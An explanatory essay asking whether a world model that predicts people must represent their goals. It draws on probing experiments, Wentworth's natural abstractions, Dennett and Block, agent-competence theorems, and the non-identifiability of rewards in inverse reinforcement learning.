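# Does predicting a world with people in it require a model of what they want?

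## The claim and what it would take for a predictor to represent a goal

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how the system's surroundings will change, sometimes depending on the system's own actions. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of the world in their minds and use them to try out actions before acting. Engineers now build learned world models for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, and they also apply the term to some video generators and language models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term broadly as any learned representation of an environment's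 structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

Such a model is trained mostly to predict what comes next. Given a recording up to some moment, it assigns a probability to each possible next observation, which may be a video frame, the position of a car or a word. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the observation that really followed gets a higher probability. Formally, it seeks the θ that maximises the sum, over all the recordings, of log p<sub>θ</sub>(o<sub>t+1</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), where o<sub>t+1</sub> is the next observation, h<sub>t</sub> the history up to time t, and a<sub>t</sub> the action the system takes. A passive predictor, such as a model trained on internet video, learns from observations alone, so its formula omits a<sub>t</sub>. Neither version of the formula contains a term for what the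 people in the recordings want.

### The argument in steps

Several researchers have concluded that a good enough predictor must pick up human goals. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that predicting the next word well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of any people who produced it. John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) applies the claim to any model of the real world with enough predictive power. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes a more careful case for text. A writer's beliefs and desires produce an intention, which produces the words, so a model given only the words can predict the rest of a document better by inferring something about the writer. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes do this, and that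 their inferences are approximate and partial.

The general argument runs as follows.

1. People are part of the environment that a world model predicts.
2. What people do depends on their goals.
3. An accurate prediction must capture whatever the behaviour depends on.
4. So an accurate world model represents people's goals.

Steps 3 and 4 are the disputed ones. The trouble with step 3 is that behaviour can depend on a goal that makes no difference to the predictions a particular model has to produce, and something else in the recordings may carry the same information. Step 4 depends on the meaning of "represents", which people use for at least four different things.

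### Four senses of "represents a goal"

Take a goal to be an outcome that a person acts to bring about, such as reaching a café. Then the goal may be:

- *embedded*: the model contains enough information to fix the goal, however hard it would be to extract;
- *decodable*: a simple readout of the model's internal state recovers the goal;
- *used in prediction*: changing the decoded goal inside the model changes the predicted behaviour accordingly;
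- *available to a planner*: the part of the system that chooses actions can take the goal as an input or a target.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. The clearest demonstrations come from physics, where an experimenter can calculate exactly the quantity that a network might represent. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained networks to predict the next state of simple physical systems. They then tested for energy, which stays constant as such a system moves, using a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity fitted to match the energy. A wave's full state determines its energy, so a network that receives the state has all the information it needs. Yet in a network trained to predict the wave's next state, the probe recovered energy with an R² of only 0.13, where 1 is a perfect fit. When Liao and Cao trained a network on the same wave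 with a target that depended on energy, the R² was 0.99.

A network can also encode a quantity without using it to make its prediction, as Liao and Cao's pendulum network shows. A probe recovered the pendulum's energy perfectly (R² of 1.00). But when Liao and Cao replaced the energy value inside the network with one from a different swing, the predicted next state did not follow the change (correlation of −0.01). They also trained a second output on the same internal activity to give the turning point of the swing, which depends on energy, and this output followed the new value closely (0.97). Among models from which the relevant quantity could be decoded perfectly, those that used it more were also more accurate in unfamiliar conditions (correlation of 0.97).

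The result may not carry over to people, since energy is not a desire. But *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in a language model's truthful and deceptive answers. Many of the internal features a probe relied on reflected the behaviour but did little to cause it.

A network can also use the information that a probe decodes from it. Andreas built a toy encyclopaedia from three types of author, each with a different set of beliefs, and trained a small network on 10,000 of its articles without authorship labels. Halfway through an article, a linear readout recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's initial state to the average for one type made it write statements of that type 89% of the time. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.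 Their transformers predicted the joint behaviour of simulated agents that react to one another, and a probe recovered an almost perfect estimate of each agent's hidden state. When the researchers replaced the estimate for one agent with one from a different history, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to what the new estimate implied. Some of the processes they tried resisted this steering. The hidden states also belonged to small automata without goals, so the experiment shows that a predictor can track and use an agent's internal state, but not that it tracks a goal.

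A predictor can represent a goal without making it available for planning. Suppose a car's forecaster estimates a pedestrian's destination but passes only the predicted path to the planner, the software that steers. The planner then has no access to the destination, even though the forecaster used it to predict the path. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of predictive models for robots, makes a similar distinction, noting that a plausible predicted future doesn't establish that the model responds faithfully to the robot's actions or that it helps with decisions. Zhu points out that passive predictors also average over whatever behaviour the recordings contain, which limits their use for planning.

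### What training rewards

Step 3 has an exact counterpart in the theory of prediction. Let s be the summary of the past from which a model predicts. The summary loses nothing of use if

P(future | past) = P(future | s).

Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, showed that the smallest one puts two histories into the same state exactly when both give the same distribution over futures. Training favours summaries that meet the condition, because the average penalty for predicting from s instead of from the whole past equals the information about the future that s has dropped, which is zero when the condition holds. Small transformers seem to get close. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, found that networks trained only to predict the next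 symbol had internal states laid out like the beliefs of an ideal observer about the process behind the symbols.

Now put a person with an unknown goal g into the recording. The ideal prediction is a weighted average over the goals the person might have:

P(future | past) = Σ<sub>g</sub> P(g | past) · P(future | past, g).

Training rewards the model for getting the distribution on the left-hand side right, so s has to carry information about a goal only to the extent that the goal changes that distribution. If the past gives no evidence about which goal a person has, or if several goals fit the same behaviour, s doesn't have to distinguish between those goals. Even when the goal does affect the distribution, the model needs only the sum and can reach it without computing the separate terms.

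Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, studied a case simple enough to check. Their simulated walkers move on a grid and must finish, after exactly 20 steps, on one of two squares, four places to the left or right of the start. Each walker's endpoint is fixed at the start, so the walker has a destination in a minimal sense. But a predictor needs only the walker's position and the time, because the odds of each endpoint can be calculated from them. The researchers found this summary early in the trained transformers, where coordinates for position and time accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation in activity across their experiments. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, predicted equally well but mixed the same information with other things. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't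 determine how a network represents position, let alone whether it represents a destination separately.

### The walkers and the café

For example, at a junction, 70% of walkers go left to a café and 30% go right to an exit. They all walk alike for the first three seconds of every recording.

How much the goal is worth depends on the horizon, that is, how far ahead the prediction reaches. Over three seconds it is worth nothing, because coffee drinkers and people who are leaving do the same thing. Over six seconds the prediction has to cover the turn. Without any knowledge of the goal the best forecast is 70 to 30, and the uncertainty that remains is

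−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits per walker.

Someone who knew each walker's goal would be certain of the turn, so knowing it removes an average of 0.88 bits of uncertainty per walker. But a model can remove that uncertainty only if the past reveals the goal. If everybody looks the same on the way to the junction, the best possible summary of the past gives every walker a 70% chance of turning left. That is a behavioural regularity, a pattern in what people do that helps predict their actions without representing what anyone wants.

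Suppose instead that half of the café-goers carry an empty cup and nobody else does. Then 35% of all walkers carry a cup, and all of them are going to the café. For the other 65%, the probability of going to the café drops to about 54%, which leaves almost a full bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty falls from 0.88 to 0.65 bits. Noticing the cup therefore reduces uncertainty by 0.23 bits per walker, about a quarter of the reduction from knowing the goal itself, and training can reward it by no more than that.

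Real networks sometimes retain more information than short-horizon prediction requires. In another version of the grid world, Brenner and colleagues placed obstacles so that three squares gave identical odds for the walker's next step but led to different later paths. Their transformers, trained only to predict next steps, still represented the three squares differently. This gives some support to the claim about goals, though the networks retained position, which they could compute with little effort by averaging the moves so far.

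When someone has a cup, a model could record either "turns left" or "wants coffee". Both save the same number of bits, because in these recordings everyone who wants coffee turns left and nobody else does. They predict different turns once the café moves to the right-hand corridor. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is later used in. A model that has learned to give "left" a 99% probability for anyone with a cup now has a loss of log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits for each of them. A model that has learned "wants coffee", and can find the café in the new scene, gives "right" the 99% and has a loss of about 0.01 bits. No test on the old recordings could have distinguished the two models. If the training data had covered many junctions, with the café on different sides, the rule "turns left" would have failed during training.

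Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a general result of this kind that covers prediction tasks. A system that stays close to the best possible performance across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever generates its data. The result depends on this robustness, and good accuracy on the training distribution is not enough. The theorem gives only limited support for step 4, because it requires near-best performance under a very wide range of changes to the variables involved. The proof also reconstructs the causal model from the system's choices under those changes, so it shows that the structure is embedded in the sense above but leaves open whether any simple readout would find it.

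Knowing the goal would not be enough to predict behaviour after the café moves, because a regular customer who has not heard about the move still turns left. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that AI agents pose the same problem. An observer may know what an agent is trying to maximise and see the results of every choice it could make in one environment, yet be unable to determine what it will do in a changed one, because agents with different internal models of the world can behave identically until the change. In the paper's example, two internal models that a medical AI might have fit all the same observations but lead it to choose opposite treatments once a second drug holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed level. A predictor of people has to deal with unknown goals as well as unknown beliefs.

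Two tests of the argument come from theory. Four come from systems that predict pedestrians, simple object-seeking agents, road traffic or people on video, and two from systems that use such predictions to plan their own actions.

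## A molecule-by-molecule simulation of people

Suppose a computer stores the position and velocity of every molecule in a few people and the rooms around them, and uses physics alone to calculate where each molecule goes next. John Wentworth starts from such a simulation in *Alignment By Default*, his 2020 essay on whether AI systems might learn human values without any special effort. The simulation would predict everything these people do. If one of them is about to walk to a café, the simulated molecules of her legs and shoes will move towards it. But the program stores only the molecules' positions and velocities, so a programmer who searched its memory would find no entry for her wish for coffee.

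Wentworth concludes that the simulation has human values embedded in it, just as the physical people do. By values he means roughly what people care about, including their goals and preferences. He thinks any sufficiently predictive model also has these values embedded in it, whatever its form, because it has to predict the people who hold them. He also concludes that predictive power alone is not enough to locate the values in the model. To use them, for instance as a target for a planner, someone would need a rule that takes the molecules as input and outputs what the people want. The simulation runs without that rule, and more accurate physics would not supply it. Wentworth points out that trees raise the same difficulty, since a molecular model of a forest contains all the information about its trees but doesn't identify any of them.

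So the simulation passes the weakest of the four tests, since the people's goals are embedded in it. It fails the next test because no simple readout of molecular positions recovers those goals.

### Dennett's Martians

Almost forty years earlier, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had used a similar case to argue that beliefs and desires are real. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes predicting behaviour by taking the intentional stance. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. An observer who takes the physical stance uses only the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics.

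Robert Nozick, another philosopher, had objected to him that Martians, if they were intelligent enough, could predict people by physics alone, much as an engineer predicts what a thermostat will do. They could work out the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance without supposing that anyone on Wall Street wanted anything. Beliefs and desires would then seem to be only an aid for observers with limited minds.

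Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But if they do not see that endlessly many other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern.

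Dennett adds a contest in which a Martian and a human listen to a Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. They hear her side of the conversation, from which they learn that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss for dinner, and that she wants a bottle of wine picked up on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after tracing a huge number of physical interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision. The human's success looks like magic to him. Dennett says that such patterns in human behaviour absorb physical disturbances. The human can ignore the junction because the driver is trying to get home and will deal with whatever happens on the road.

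The argument gives good reason to think that goals are real, but it doesn't show that an accurate predictor has to find them. The Martian predicts the dinner guest correctly. He could also rerun his calculation with different finger movements and see the same order reach the market. He lacks the general statement that covers all these cases, but no single prediction requires it. Dennett notes that a Martian who enters a contest must already regard his opponent as having beliefs and a wish to win, so the Martians cannot lack the concepts altogether. But this doesn't apply to a network trained on recordings, because it has no opponents.

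### A table of every conversation

The molecular simulation contains a copy of each person, but *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which the philosopher Ned Block published in the same year as Dennett's essay, describes a machine that doesn't. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's contributions make sense. They might model that side on Block's Aunt Bertha and include only what she would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After each reply, it keeps only the conversations that match the whole exchange so far and picks again. If the programmers have done this well, the list predicts Aunt Bertha's side of any such conversation.

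Block said the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" and used it to argue that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence and that its inner workings are irrelevant. On either view, nothing in the lookup represents what Aunt Bertha wants. The method also extends beyond conversation. Block argues that senses of limited resolution can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so a table could in principle cover everything a person does.

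The table also weakens the claim that every sufficiently predictive model embeds human values. A molecular copy of Aunt Bertha includes whatever in her brain makes her want one thing rather than another, but the table includes only her replies. If two different sets of goals would produce the same replies in every possible conversation, the table doesn't determine which set she has.

### The reply from limited resources

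Nobody could build either predictor. For the table, Block cites an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, which gives

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each remark helps less than one might hope. The questioner still makes 50 of the 100 remarks, so there are still some 10<sup>750</sup> paths through the table. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, which is enough for an argument about the concept of intelligence but no help to an engineer.

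A particle simulation does not grow explosively as the forecast gets longer, as Block notes of a version he describes, because a longer forecast only repeats the same calculation. But it needs the starting state of every particle, which no camera records, and a human body has more than 10<sup>27</sup> atoms.

Any real predictor must therefore work from a much shorter description of people. According to the reply from limited resources, a good short description will contain goals. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that data contain a pattern if they can be described in fewer bits than it takes to list them item by item. His example is a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing the dots takes 900 bits, but if they form regular black and white bars with a few stray dots, giving the rule for the bars and then the exceptions takes fewer. Describing people by their goals can save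 far more bits. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick comes at him, but it would be hopeless to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

Recording where people want to go can take less information than recording their movements. Suppose 1,000 people walk through a town, each turning left or right at 20 junctions. A list of their turns takes 20,000 bits. If each person takes the shortest route to one of eight places, recording their destinations takes 3 bits per person, or 3,000 bits in total. The model also needs a map and a method for finding routes, but all the walkers share those, so each new walker adds 3 bits instead of 20.

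Wentworth's version of the reply rests on what he calls natural abstractions, which are summaries of everything about a thing that affects things far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree don't matter to someone across the field, because random motion in the air wipes out their influence. The word "tree" summarizes the information that remains. A molecular simulation doesn't need such summaries, because it tracks every detail at every step. A real network has limited capacity, so Wentworth expects it to use them. As evidence, he cites neural networks of several designs in which a single neuron, or a direction in the activity of a few neurons, responds to trees, though nobody specified what a tree is.

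Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, as one part of the information in the summary. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a simple embedding of human values, and his proposal for using those values depends on such an embedding. The figure is a personal judgement, and he says that much of his doubt is about how to think about the properties of natural abstractions, rather than about the things that have those properties.

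In later comments on the essay, he narrowed the claim substantially. He remained fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident about values themselves, which differ between cultures far more than the category of trees does. A network could therefore represent cafés and people neatly without representing what anyone wants from a café.

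Chess provides a better argument for modeling goals in particular. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considers what a weak player can predict from believing that Garry Kasparov is a great one. The weak player can only guess at the best move, and would make the same guess for an ordinary grandmaster, but can still predict that Kasparov will win. A comment on the essay contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. Someone who knows the odds of each bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but predicting the result of the chess game requires knowing that Kasparov is trying to win.

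Strictly, only a limited predictor needs to know what Kasparov wants in order to forecast the result. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given all the moves before it, so anyone who had exactly the right odds for every move in every position could calculate Kasparov's chance of winning without considering his aims. A weak player's estimates of those odds are much too imprecise for that. If he simulated a game by drawing moves from them, his simulated Kasparov would play like a weak player and might well lose. Knowing that Kasparov wants to win, and is good at it, corrects the weak player's forecast of the result but leaves him as uncertain about the moves as before.

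### Goals, or any short summary that works

The argument from compression supports any short description that predicts well, whether or not it includes goals. In the town of 1,000 walkers, suppose that everyone follows the same route to the railway station. Twenty bits are then enough to record the correct turn at every junction for the whole population, and a model that stores them needs neither a map nor a method of finding routes. Here, behavioural regularities give a shorter description than goals do. Goals give the shorter description when people want different things, start from different places and meet obstacles, and when the model needs the map anyway to predict what they will see.

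A summary can also look like a goal without being one. Dennett recalls an electrician who explained how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. The intentional stance works for lightning, up to a point, and for thermostats and clams. So a network might represent a walker by the place where she will end up, and use the same kind of variable for a ball rolling into a hollow. This variable would compress both well, but it would not distinguish an outcome that someone acts to bring about from one that merely happens. Blocking the way would reveal the difference, because the walker would look for another route and the ball would stop.

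How well a goal summarises behaviour depends on what the model has to predict. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour. Dennett's own example shows one difficulty. "Coming home with the boss and a bottle of wine" leaves out every turn of the steering wheel, and nobody could recover the turns from it. The summary works very well for predicting who arrives for dinner but poorly for predicting the next half-second of driving. Zhu writes that a world model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose, and that different models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction.

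Compression may not single out one description of a person, even among descriptions in terms of goals. Dennett allows that two observers could have compact, reliable accounts of the same person's beliefs and desires and still disagree on a crucial case. Each would dismiss the other's successes as noise. He thinks there might be no deeper fact about the person that settles which account is right.

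### Concepts unlike ours

Another objection is that a network will compress, but not in concepts people would recognise. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) says his best guess is that this is his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, and he puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10 to 20%.

Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of the electron inside an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours less well when they are tied to action, and least well when they are what he calls reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness is not a feature of the environment, and a system with nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He argues that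 human values are heavily reflective. Wentworth agrees that many of them are, noting that much of what people want concerns their own pleasure, pain and other experiences.

Another participant in the discussion replied that human behaviour depends on those same human internals. A system that predicts people efficiently should therefore contain their values as fairly explicit variables, whatever its own mind is like. It would even help to represent values that people state but don't live by, because people use them to think about themselves and this affects what they do. He added that knowing the right answer helps to predict the mistakes of students in a mathematics class.

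This reply is persuasive about a network's incentive to track what causes people's behavior, but less so about the form that tracking would take. The network may divide up those causes differently from the way people do. For example, a single variable for "will probably leave within a minute" could combine boredom, hunger and a train to catch. The objection applies much more strongly to wanting an evening to be pleasant than to wanting to reach a café, because reaching a café is an outcome in the outside world, which a system can describe without sharing any human feeling.

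### What competence at many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a certain kind of ability requires a world model. The proof covers agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal may be a single state to reach, a series of up to n sub-goals in order, or a choice between such series. An agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The proof requires no assumptions about how the agent works inside.

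They do make assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the current state in full. The odds of moving from one state to another depend only on that state and the agent's action, and they never change. Every state can be reached from every other. Under these conditions the agent's choices determine an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

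√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a door opens on half of all pushes, P = 0.5. If a perfect agent can handle 51 sub-goals in a row, the estimate of P is within 0.1 of the true value. For an agent with half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.14. Longer goals lower the maximum error in both cases.

In the proof, one gives the agent choices between goals. For example, one can ask it to bring about either "the door opens on at most 20 of 50 pushes" or "it opens on more than 20". A competent agent picks the likelier one. Repeating the question with other numbers shows where its choice switches, and one can work out from the switching point how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is good only at immediate results may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

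In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simpler version of the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions.

This result supports the idea that a competent system must learn how the world responds to it. It gives much less support to the idea that the system must learn what other people want, because the goals in the theorem are the agent's own and are supplied by the researchers. The researchers compare their result with planning, which derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour and a world model. Their theorem derives the world model from the agent's behaviour and goal. It shows that the model is embedded in the agent's choices, but the researchers note that it doesn't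 show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

In the theorem, people are only part of the environment. A delivery robot that can carry out many errands on a crowded pavement must have learned how likely a pedestrian is to step aside when it approaches. A list of such probabilities would satisfy the theorem, even if it left out where anyone is going. The theorem's assumptions also fit people badly. Pedestrians learn and change their habits, and one frightened by the robot may never trust it again. Most importantly, the robot cannot see their goals. Two people who look alike and stand in the same spot may walk off in different directions, so the visible state does not determine the probabilities of what happens next.

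Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about such hidden variables. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. But even a hidden variable that gives all the correct probabilities may not be a goal. The robot on the pavement, for example, might predict who will step aside just as well from knowing who is in a hurry as from knowing who is going to the station.

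## One pattern of behaviour, several possible goals

A predictor may know the exact probability of everything a person might do and still leave open what she wants. Suppose that someone who can have either A or B picks A 88% of the time. Economists and machine-learning researchers often describe such choices with a rule that makes better options more likely but allows for mistakes:

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))).

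Here R is a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes that represents what the person wants, and β measures how reliably she chooses the higher-scoring option. At β = 0 she picks at random. With a large positive β she almost always takes the higher-scoring option, and with a negative β she tends to take the lower-scoring one. The probability that she picks A depends only on β multiplied by the difference R(A) − R(B). Whenever that product is 2, the probability is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>) ≈ 0.88.

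| Account of the person | β | R(A), R(B) | Predicted share of A | What a helper would fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A and chooses fairly well | 1 | 2, 0 | 88% | A |
| Wants A half as much and chooses more reliably | 2 | 1, 0 | 88% | A |
| Wants B and chooses badly | −1 | 0, 2 | 88% | B |
| A bare table of frequencies | none | none | 88% | No answer |

No further choices between A and B would favour one of these accounts over another.

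The two accounts with a positive β differ only in how much is at stake for her. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study the same ambiguity in two-player games, where a highly rational player with little to gain behaves exactly like an erratic one with a lot to gain. They remove the ambiguity by setting the overall size of the rewards by convention. In their simulations, the method correctly recovered the relative importance of different rewards even when the assumed size was wrong by a factor of ten. A helper serving one person can therefore ignore the overall size, but it would matter in choosing between two people who both wanted the last A. The method allows only positive values of β, so it rules out in advance the possibility that she wants B.

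### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

The AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extended the problem from one choice to everything a person might do. In their set-up, an environment consists of states, actions and the odds that an action in one state leads to another. The person's policy π gives her action in every state. A reward function R scores every action in every state between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and produces a policy, so it contains all her rationality, her mistakes and her biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if

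p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows both the environment and π perfectly, and so can predict every action and has nothing left to learn from watching. Yet every possible reward function fits the person, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. A helper who knows nothing about the planner therefore has no safe course of action. By a theorem they adapt from earlier work on corrupted rewards, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half as large as the worst loss possible.

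Three of the pairs that fit are easy to construct for any person:

- *Fully rational.* The reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account she wanted to dial every wrong number she ever dialled.
- *Fully anti-rational.* The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the lowest. Everything she does is then the worst thing she could have done.
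- *No preferences.* The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces π anyway.

### Why the simplest pair need not be the sensible one

Scientists often have several explanations for the same data and prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an object by K, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits the person gives π in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. For some small constant c, then,

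K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But each of the three pairs above needs only a program for π and a few extra lines, so all three are close to the minimum. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference, because the pair with no preferences runs about as fast as π.

The sensible account also has an opposite of almost the same length. For any pair (p, R), we can reverse the sign of every reward and add an instruction to the planner to reverse the signs again before planning. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour while attributing to the person the opposite of everything she wants.

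The extra minus signs may make the opposite account longer, and even a few symbols can matter. The usual way of turning program length into probability halves the probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make an account about a thousand times less likely. However, the size of the gap, and even which account is shorter, depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-symbol name. Their results apply to what they call reasonable languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code.

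They also argue, without proof, that the sensible pair is much longer than the three simple ones, because it has to record which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A predictor needs only the prices people will pay, while a sensible pair must also specify how far each price was from what the goods were worth to the buyer. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) objected that an earlier draft had not justified this assumption, but was convinced by the researchers' reply.

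The conjecture still seems doubtful to me as a claim about length alone, because a sensible pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour.

If people's brains work by wanting things and planning how to get them, the most compact program for π may consist of a planner and a reward function. Each of the three simple pairs needs a program for π, so each would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer than it. Nobody has ruled this out. But the brain may not divide neatly into separate parts for wanting and planning, and even if it does, the opposite account is still about as short.

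### What a predictor may still contain

Many pairs of a goal and a way of pursuing it produce the same policy, so accurate prediction does not single out one account of what people want. A predictor could still contain such an account. One network might predict the 88% from something like a table, while another might reach the same figure by estimating what the person wants and working out how she would pursue it. In the second network, the goal could be both decodable and used in prediction.

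Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the inner workings matter. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. These motives are opposites, but calling is a reasonable way to pursue either one given what she believes.

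Someone who could read Alice's program could tell whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, if the variables mean what their names suggest. The same condition applies to a network that predicts people. A variable that tracks where a walker will end up could represent a place she wants to reach or one she keeps failing to avoid. The network's prediction would be the same in both cases, so calling the variable a "goal" is the researcher's interpretation.

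Block's table of conversations already cast doubt on the claim that every good predictor has goals embedded in it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result strengthens that doubt, because behaviour determines a goal only when combined with an assumption about planning. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either by watching a system or by probing its internal states. On this view, researchers learn only how well a formal model fits the system. The poker case gives some reason to think this conclusion is too strong, because the two programs would behave differently on another hand. With weak cards against a confident Bob, the Alice who wants money folds, while the Alice who wants to lose calls.

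### Watching the same person in different environments

Changing the situation is also the main remedy in inverse reinforcement learning. Most of the field's theorems assume a known planner, usually a version of the exponential rule above that also accounts for future rewards.

For example, a visitor faces two buttons and presses the left one 88% of the time. It opens a door to a garden, and the right one opens a door to a cellar. Let a be how much more she likes pressing the left button for its own sake, and b how much more she values ending up in the garden. With β = 1, her behaviour shows only that

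a + b = 2.

She may care only about the garden or only about the button. Suppose an engineer swaps the wires, so that the left button opens the cellar. Her preference for the left button becomes a − b. If she still presses it 88% of the time, then a − b = 2, so a = 2 and b = 0, and she cares only about the button. If the figure falls to 12%, then a = 0 and b = 2, and she cares only about the garden. If it falls to 50%, then a = b = 1, and she cares about both equally.

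Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the general version. With n states and k actions, a reward function contains nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With 10 states and 4 actions, for instance, behaviour gives 30 numbers and the reward function has 40. The missing numbers correspond to the value v(s) of being in each state s. Whatever values one chooses for v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy:

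R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ<sub>s′</sub> T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here T gives the probability of reaching each next state s′, and γ is the weight the person gives to the next step compared with the present one. The second theorem compares two settings that have the same reward but differ in T or γ. If the difference is large enough in a precise sense, the two policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice. The observer must know β, T and γ in both settings.

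Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an experimenter who can design the environments needs few experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows, since the number required grows only logarithmically. This result requires strong assumptions, none of which reliably holds for people on a pavement. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists them: the agent must see the whole state, choose optimally and do so equally well in every new environment, and the observer must be able to intervene.

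Recent work has extended the theory without removing the basic ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the same freedom in the reward function remains when states and actions vary continuously. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a convention to pick one reward function from the set that fits. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) warn that if such a convention is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly and then fail when the environment changes.

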